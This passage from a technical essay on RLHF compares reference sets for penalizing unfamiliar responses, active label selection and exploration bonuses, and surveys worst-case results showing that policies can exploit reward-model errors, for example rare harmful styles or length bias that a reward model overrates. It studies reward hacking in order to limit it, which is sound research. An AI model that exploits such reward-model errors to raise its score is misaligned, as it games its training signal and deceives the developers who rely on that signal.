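Updating the reference set for IBL's distance needs a stricter condition, because a developer can sample from a newer policy at any time without having anyone label the samples. Re-estimating μ and Σ from that policy is justified once the reward model has trained on labelled pairs from it and accurately predicts preferences on held-out pairs from it. A change in the policy or a rise in its reward isn't a sufficient reason.

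After several rounds, the labelled pairs come from several policies, and pooling their outputs can mislead. Suppose two policies each supply half the pairs, and a feature averages 0 for one policy and 6 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The pooled outputs have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. But if both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the average squared difference within pairs is only 2, which corresponds to a variance of 1, and the labels include no comparison between the two policies' styles. The pooled center would also be at 3, so responses near 3 would have the smallest distance and count as most familiar, even though both policies rarely produce them.

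A better approach is to keep a separate center and covariance for each labelled policy and use the smallest distance. A response is then familiar if it resembles the outputs of any policy that people have judged. With unlabelled windows of a policy's outputs, the larger distance was safer because the later windows contained no new evidence about the reward. Using the smallest distance is justified only if the reward model still trains on the old pairs. Retraining also changes IBL's encoder, so the developer has to recompute every center and covariance from stored responses.

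Pairs whose responses come from different policies, as in Llama 2, provide evidence about differences between those policies. In the example, the average squared difference in such a pair would be 1 + 1 + 36 = 38.

### Refitting the behavior policy

In BSPO, retraining ScoreLM on the pooled labelled responses updates the behavior policy β and the reward together. Refitting β alone on the policy's latest outputs would mark new tokens as supported even though the reward model had received no new training on them.

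Pooling can also remove a token's support by diluting its probability. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.0002 in the first round, above BSPO's threshold of 0.0001, and the policies in the next three rounds never used it. If all four rounds reach that point in the text equally often, the pooled probability is 0.00005 and the token loses support, even though the labels that covered it are still in the training data. A token that first appears in the fourth round is diluted too, so it needs a probability above 0.0004 in that round to gain support. Fitting β separately to each round, and accepting a token that passes the threshold in any of them, would avoid both problems.

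### When a response becomes familiar

These updates all follow the rule that a response should enter the reference set only after someone has labelled it and the reward model has trained on the label. Nie and colleagues' results support both parts of this rule. Their November reward model was right on only 61.9% of the December pairs, even though those pairs had labels, and accuracy rose to 74.2% once a reward model had trained on them.

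Some new labels are never used to train the reward model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes sending pairs to a stronger language model during reinforcement learning when the reward model is uncertain, and using the verdicts directly in the policy update. It mentions training the reward model on those verdicts only as a possible extension. Penalizing such a pair for unfamiliarity would make no sense, because its reward doesn't depend on the uncertain model. But the pair shouldn't enter the reference set, because the reward model hasn't been trained on the verdict and will score similar responses no more reliably than before.

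Retraining the reward model without outside judgment is not enough either. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model by treating the new policy's responses as better than the old policy's. The reward model got slightly worse when it was trained only on these comparisons. If the policy has improved its score by exploiting an error in the reward model, these labels reinforce that error.

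Even responses that meet the rule may have unreliable rewards. In Bai and colleagues' work, the RLHF models' responses met it, but the reward model chose correctly only 67% of the time. On the latest batch of live conversations between Meta's annotators and characters, the December reward model's accuracy was just 66.9%. The developer should therefore hold back some pairs from each round and test the reward model on them, as Meta did with 1,000 examples from every Llama 2 batch. If accuracy is poor, the new responses can stay in the training data while the penalty on similar ones stays in place.

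The rule doesn't require people to label everything the policy generates. With a distance measure, we can place some trust in the reward model's scores for responses near the labelled ones, so labelling a representative sample from each policy can be enough.

### Using distance to choose what to label

The uncertainty score that penalizes unfamiliar responses can also identify the most useful ones to label. Adding one response to M_D changes its determinant, a measure of the total information it records, by a simple factor:

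det(M_D + eeᵀ) = det(M_D) · (1 + eᵀ M_D⁻¹ e)

The last term is the square of AdvPO's score with b = 1, so the response with the highest uncertainty adds the most. But people label pairs, and two very unusual responses may be nearly identical to each other. Shen and colleagues therefore work with the difference δ between the two embeddings. With M now standing for their matrix of weighted differences, the best single pair to add is the one with the largest

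p(1 − p) · δᵀ M⁻¹ δ

One type of rule for choosing which pairs to label favors pairs that differ in ways the existing labels haven't covered and whose outcome is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, and rules of this type performed best and most consistently. Comparing responses to different prompts helped further, probably because such pairs also provide information about features that cancel when the prompts are the same.

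For each prompt, *ActiveUltraFeedback* estimates a lower and an upper bound on the reward of every candidate response, uses those bounds to choose a pair, collects a label for it, and retrains the reward model on everything labelled so far.

Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses from the current policy and pick the pair on which their 100 small networks' predictions of the winner differ most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With this selection, fewer than 20,000 labels achieved the same win rate as 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from updating the policy continuously, not from selection. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates fitted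 curves well beyond the data.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It used online DPO to compare random selection with a rule that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters response pairs by their reward gap. With the same number of labels for each, random selection was hard to beat. Responses from the current policy may already be informative enough for random selection to do well. The rule also chooses prompts by the policy's uncertainty about what to write, which can be high even when the reward model has plenty of evidence.

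### Exploring responses that the penalty discourages

Selection is limited to the responses that a policy writes. A penalty on unfamiliar responses makes them rarer, so fewer reach the labelers and they stay unfamiliar. In the red wine example, AdvPO with short answers as its center pulls the policy away from long guides. If all the new pairs come from that policy, people will compare more short answers, M_D will make short answers look even safer, and the penalty on guides may never be tested.

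A KL penalty can have the same effect. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) consider online DPO with two possible responses, where the starting policy rarely writes the better one. Labelers would recognize the better response immediately, but they might never see it. The paper proves that with a KL strength of λ and one labelled pair per round, the policy can remain clearly worse than the best one for about ½ exp(1/(8λ)) rounds. That is about six rounds for λ = 0.05 and about 134,000 for λ = 0.01.

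Exploration bonuses are meant to solve this by making unfamiliar responses more attractive. One version trains the reward model both to fit the labels and to raise the highest KL-penalized reward any policy could achieve. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus doesn't change the resulting policy. Training can increase the bonus simply by adding the same number to every score, which affects neither the preference loss nor the policy. With several alternatives to the KL divergence, the bonus even favors responses the reference policy already produces often.

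Fixing the zero of the reward closes this loophole. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses must average zero, the same bonus becomes

−λ · average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), with y drawn from π₀

which is larger when the trained policy moves probability away from what the reference policy usually writes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online method whose bonus includes a separate calibration policy for this kind of purpose. XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds an equivalent term directly to DPO. In a small experiment it matched other versions of online DPO with far fewer labels. Li and colleagues instead adjust the bonus according to the reference policy's probabilities, so that rarely written responses gain the most, and their method generally beat the same training without a bonus.

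What an unusual response is compared with also matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that exploration is harder with preferences because each label depends on the difference between two rewards. Comparing two unusual responses may show which is better without showing whether either is good. XPO draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so the new response is compared with a known standard. Such pairs would suit AdvPO, which also measures the policy against reference responses.

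A developer can penalize unfamiliar responses and still explore them by using two policies. The policy meant for release trains with the penalty, while an exploratory policy trained without it supplies some of the pairs for labeling. For red wine stains, the SFT policy could be the exploratory one, since it already writes long guides. Having annotators compare those guides with short answers would show whether the penalty on the guides was justified. Nie and colleagues already collect labels in a similar way. Their annotators compare replies from a pool of models, along with replies rewritten according to expert instructions, so they can judge an unusual reply without anyone having to release a model that writes it.

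## Where the choices agree and where they conflict

Until developers can collect new labels, they have to pick a reference set from the data they already have. The choice matters only for responses that are familiar under one set and unfamiliar under another.

### Two responses under every reference set

Suppose a reward model's embedding has two uncorrelated entries, one for a response's length and one for its amount of formatting. Several models wrote the labelled responses in plain prose of very different lengths. These responses average (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 for length and 0.5 for formatting. The SFT policy writes answers of similar length but varied formatting. Its answers average (1, 0), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.

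Response A, at (3, 0), is long and plain. Response B, at (1, 2), has the SFT policy's usual length and heavy formatting. Their Mahalanobis distances are:

- A from the labelled data: 3 / 2 = 1.5
- B from the labelled data: √( (1 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)² ) = 4.03
- A from the SFT outputs: (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4
- B from the SFT outputs: 2 / 1 = 2

If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, 99% of a set's own responses lie within 3.03 of its center. With that cut-off, the labelled data make A familiar and B unfamiliar, and the SFT outputs do the reverse.

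A threshold on probability density agrees with the distance from whichever data the density model was fitted to. For a normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the density at distance D is

exp(−D² / 2) / (2π s₁ s₂)

Under the labelled data, the density is 0.0016 at the cut-off, 0.052 at A and 0.00005 at B, so A passes and B fails. BSPO's support test also applies a threshold to a model fitted to the labelled responses, but one token at a time. A real response could therefore pass or fail for reasons that two numbers can't capture.

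The KL penalty depends on a response's log-probability under the SFT policy. With log density as a stand-in, this is −9.1 for A and −3.1 for B. If the trained policy is equally likely to write either response, A's log ratio is 6 nats larger. At λ = 0.05, A loses 0.3 points more than B, so the KL penalty favors B, as does distance from the SFT outputs.

The table also includes sets that mix the two sources or change as the policy changes. The recent outputs have the same spread as the SFT outputs.

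| Source of center and metric | Distance of A | Distance of B | Within 3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from labelled data | 1.5 | 4.03 | A |
| Both from SFT outputs | 4 | 2 | B |
| SFT center, labelled metric | 1 | 4 | A |
| Labelled center, SFT metric | 6 | 2.83 | B |
| Recent outputs centered at (2.5, 0) | 1 | 3.61 | A |
| Recent outputs centered at (1, 1.5) | 4.27 | 0.5 | B |

Here the metric determines the result, so swapping the centers changes nothing. AdvPO would still favor A with SFT outputs as its center. With recent outputs, A becomes familiar if the policy has drifted towards longer answers, and B becomes familiar if it has drifted towards formatting.

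Whether A or B is the riskier response depends on the labels. The reward model may be badly wrong about B if the labels contain little information about formatting, and it overrates A if annotators liked long answers more than they should have.

### When the choices coincide

The conflict disappears when the labelled data and the SFT outputs have the same center and spread. They roughly do if the SFT policy wrote both responses in every labelled pair and the prompts for reinforcement learning resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled prompts are household questions and the reinforcement learning prompts are programming questions, the SFT outputs will contain code that the labelled pairs lack, even though the same policy wrote both.

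The choices also agree most early in training. At the start, the policy's recent outputs are SFT outputs and every log ratio is zero. Later, small differences between the sets matter more. Suppose the standard deviation in some direction is 1 in one set and 1.2 in the other. A response 2 units from a shared center is 2 standard deviations away in the first set and 1.67 in the second, well inside the cut-off for both. At 3.3 units, the distances are 3.3 and 2.75 standard deviations, which fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

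Ordinary development practice often breaks these conditions. Public preference data usually comes from other models. A developer may also switch to a newer SFT model and keep the old reward model. This changes the KL reference, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy at the start of reinforcement learning, as in Dai and colleagues' KL baseline, but it leaves the labelled pairs the same. After several rounds of labelling, the pairs come from several policies, while the SFT outputs still represent only one.

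*CroCo* (2026) gives some evidence that the source of the preference pairs affects training. Training EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on pairs made from its own responses helped in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from a smaller model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many settings showed no gain or a slight loss. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses and not their quality, though the smaller model's answers could also be worse. Since DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment doesn't show which reference set would best predict reward errors.

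A developer can also bring the two sets closer together by changing the SFT policy. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment with a Qwen model that answers questions about images, using preference data gathered for another model family, InternVL. DPO from the original Qwen model converged slowly. Fine-tuning Qwen on the preferred responses first, and using the result as the reference policy, made training more stable.

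In the two-response example, this step would move the SFT outputs towards the labelled data, and A and B would start to get the same result under both sets. But the policy would also learn the style of the labelled responses. For red wine stains, it would replace its long guides with short answers before anyone had checked which were better.

### What familiarity cannot guarantee

Even if all the reference sets coincide, a reward model that is accurate on average over the shared set can still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves this under fairly mild conditions. Lukas, one of its authors, explains the results in a LessWrong post.

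The paper measures a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. The error is a fraction of the true reward's range.

The paper shows that any distribution that includes every possible response is safe if the reward model's error, ε, is small enough. But its guarantee holds only when ε is smaller than the probability of the least likely response, and no guarantee of this kind can allow a much larger error. A 100-token response can easily have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and no developer could train a reward model to that precision.

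If ε is the limit on a reward model's average error, a data distribution is unsafe when some bad policy produces only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. Suppose ε is 1%, and harmful answers in some unusual style, such as Lukas's example of a cat emoji in place of every space, make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model could score everything else perfectly and overrate those answers by slightly more than the full range of the reward. Its average error would be just over 0.5% of that range, within the limit, but the policy with the highest reward would produce only those harmful answers.

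Collecting different data may not help, because if there are more than 100 such styles, at least one makes up less than 1% of the data, whatever the developer collects. The paper concludes that no distribution is safe in such cases.

Another theorem covers standard RLHF, where the reference policy writes the labelled pairs and also anchors the KL penalty. It has two conditions:

1. The reference policy gives every response a probability above zero.
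2. For every prompt, at least one response has a low true reward and a sufficiently low probability under the reference policy.

Under these conditions, some reward model predicts the labelled comparisons almost perfectly on average, yet the KL-optimal policy has a regret of at least L. How rare the bad response has to be depends on ε, L, λ and the true rewards.

In the KL section's example, an overrated kind of response with a probability of 10⁻⁸ came to make up 83% of the KL-optimal policy's output. Even if those responses were terrible, they would barely raise the reward model's average error, because only about two labelled pairs in 100 million would include one. Completely wrong predictions for those pairs would add at most 0.00000002 to the average error in predicted preferences.

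Other penalties on the policy have the same problem. The paper proves a similar result for any continuous penalty with a fixed strength, provided that the responses of some worst policy are rare enough in the data. They must be rarer if the penalty is stronger. IBL's penalty is of this type when its encoder is held fixed. In the earlier example, a response at distance 40 lost 2.9 points more than a typical one, so an overestimate of 5 points would outweigh the extra penalty.

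In theory, BSPO's operator avoids this problem because it replaces the value of an unsupported token instead of subtracting from it, so even a large overestimate can't cancel the correction. But a terrible response made entirely of supported tokens can still be rare in the labelled pairs, and BSPO would leave its reward unchanged.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one possible reward model would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and calls the results weak evidence about current methods. For training without a penalty, the paper also gives a set of linear constraints that a distribution satisfies exactly when it is safe. But computing those constraints requires the true reward, so a developer can't use them to certify a real dataset.

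### New prompts and new source models

Experiments are needed to measure how accurate reward models are on unfamiliar responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. Held-out pairs from the original dataset can't reveal this gap. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore separates tests on held-out pairs from tests on datasets with other prompts, response styles and annotation rules.

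Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the effects of new prompts and new responses separately. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback responses from 17 language models, using one pair for each of 51,200 prompts. The gold labels came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They tested the reward models on either the training prompts or other UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the original 17 models or from four new ones (versions of Gemma, OLMo, SmolLM and Mistral).

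Most of the results use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. The corresponding accuracy is (1 + τ) / 2. The table gives the percentage of pairs that reward models trained with the standard loss ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Same prompts and source models | New prompts | New source models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81 | 81 | 76 | 75 |
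| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84 | 84 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 85 | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85 | 85 | 80 | 79 |

New prompts made almost no difference, while new source models caused a drop of 4 to 6 points. So a good reference set has to represent the models that wrote the labelled responses, and matching the prompts exactly matters less. But the new prompts came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test doesn't cover a change from household questions to programming.

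Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. The original 17 models ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, so many of their pairs contrasted a strong answer with a weak one. The four new models were all small, and their answers were probably closer in quality and harder to rank. Comparing pairs with similar gaps in gold reward would separate the two explanations.

Accuracy on the new source models was much higher than the 58 to 62% that Dai and colleagues found for unsupported responses. The experiments used different gold and proxy models, but the gap is probably also due to the fact that the four new models had not trained against the reward model, whereas the policy that produced Dai and colleagues' responses had. Reinforcement learning favors responses that the reward model overrates, and responses from a model that is merely unfamiliar have not been selected in this way.

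Reward models trained on the same labelled pairs can also hold up differently against optimization, depending on the training objective. Hong and colleagues found that the standard loss makes embedding lengths vary more and more, and that unfamiliar responses shift the range of those lengths. They added a penalty equal to the square of the average reward in each training batch, which discourages extreme scores. This raised accuracy on new source models by at most about 1 point. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, its gold reward kept rising with the modified reward model, whereas it stalled in the second half of training with the standard one.

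An earlier study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023), tested an OpenAssistant reward model on summaries, randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the prompts or responses. Altering the responses reduced accuracy more than altering the prompts, and even completely random prompts reduced it less than expected.

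The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar test, in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data, 65.7% after random word changes in the responses, and 70.3% after translation of the prompts into other languages. The two changes are very different, so these figures alone don't show that responses matter more than prompts.

Pikus and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy. With slight changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With large changes, confidence fell too and matched accuracy well. If the same holds for a policy's responses, those just outside the reference set need particular care, because their scores look more reliable than they are. Among unfamiliar responses, these also receive the smallest penalty if the penalty is proportional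 to distance. But random word changes produce nonsense, while a policy's responses usually stay fluent as they change, so the pattern may not apply to them.

### Shared biases in well-labelled regions

A reward model can also be wrong about responses similar to ones people have labelled thousands of times. According to Miao and colleagues, annotators often prefer more detailed answers, so reward models learn to score longer answers higher just for their length.

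Response A shows why distance from the labelled pairs misses this. Suppose length has no real value, but annotators' tastes lead the reward model to add 0.5 points per unit. A is 3 units longer than average, so the model overrates it by 1.5 points. With 1,000 labelled responses, AdvPO's score for A is

b · 3 / √(1,000 × 2²) ≈ 0.047b

With 100,000 responses, the score falls to about 0.0047b, while the error stays at 1.5 points. More labels from the same annotators make the estimate of their taste more precise, so the penalty shrinks even though the reward is no more accurate.

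Distance from the SFT outputs would penalize A, since the SFT policy rarely produces responses of that length. This is consistent with Miao and colleagues' results, in which policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and adding IBL shortened them further without lowering win rates. But IBL's distance does not measure whether the annotators were biased, so it would penalize longer answers in the same way even if people benefited from them.

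Simulations with a gold model can't detect this kind of bias, because the same model supplies the labels and defines quality. If the gold model overrates long responses, a proxy that also overrates them counts as accurate. This problem applies to Hong and colleagues' accuracy figures and to the simulations of AdvPO and BSPO.

Controlled rewrites can expose a reward model's bias among responses that are familiar under every reference set, but only for features that the developer thinks to test. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes making the preferred responses in 300 preference pairs much longer while keeping their facts and stance. Comparing the scores of these longer responses with those of other rewrites shows whether the reward model gives higher scores for length alone.

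### Changing only the reference set

No published experiment appears to have changed only the reference set while keeping the embedding, the penalty and the data fixed. Miao and colleagues compared several distance formulas and two kinds of reward model, but always measured distance from SFT outputs. *CroCo* describes changing the labelled data, and Hong and colleagues changed the test responses and the training loss.

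The most informative test would use responses like A and B, on which the sets disagree. A developer could train one reward model on pairs from other models, then compute the center and covariance twice in the same embedding, once from the labelled responses and once from SFT outputs. At a single step of reinforcement learning, the developer would collect responses that are familiar under only one of the two sets and compare each with an SFT response to the same prompt. Distance from the labelled data would be the better guide to the reward model's errors if the model picked the better response less often for responses like B, which are familiar only under the SFT set, while distance from the SFT outputs would be the better guide if it did worse on those like A, which are familiar only under the labelled set.

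This needs few labels and no extra training runs. About 330 comparisons of each kind would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 65% accuracy. The two groups should have similar gaps in quality, so that harder comparisons aren't mistaken for unfamiliar ones. The judges should not be the original annotators, and they should be told to ignore length and formatting unless these make the answer more useful. Otherwise their labels could repeat the bias that makes the reward model overrate A.
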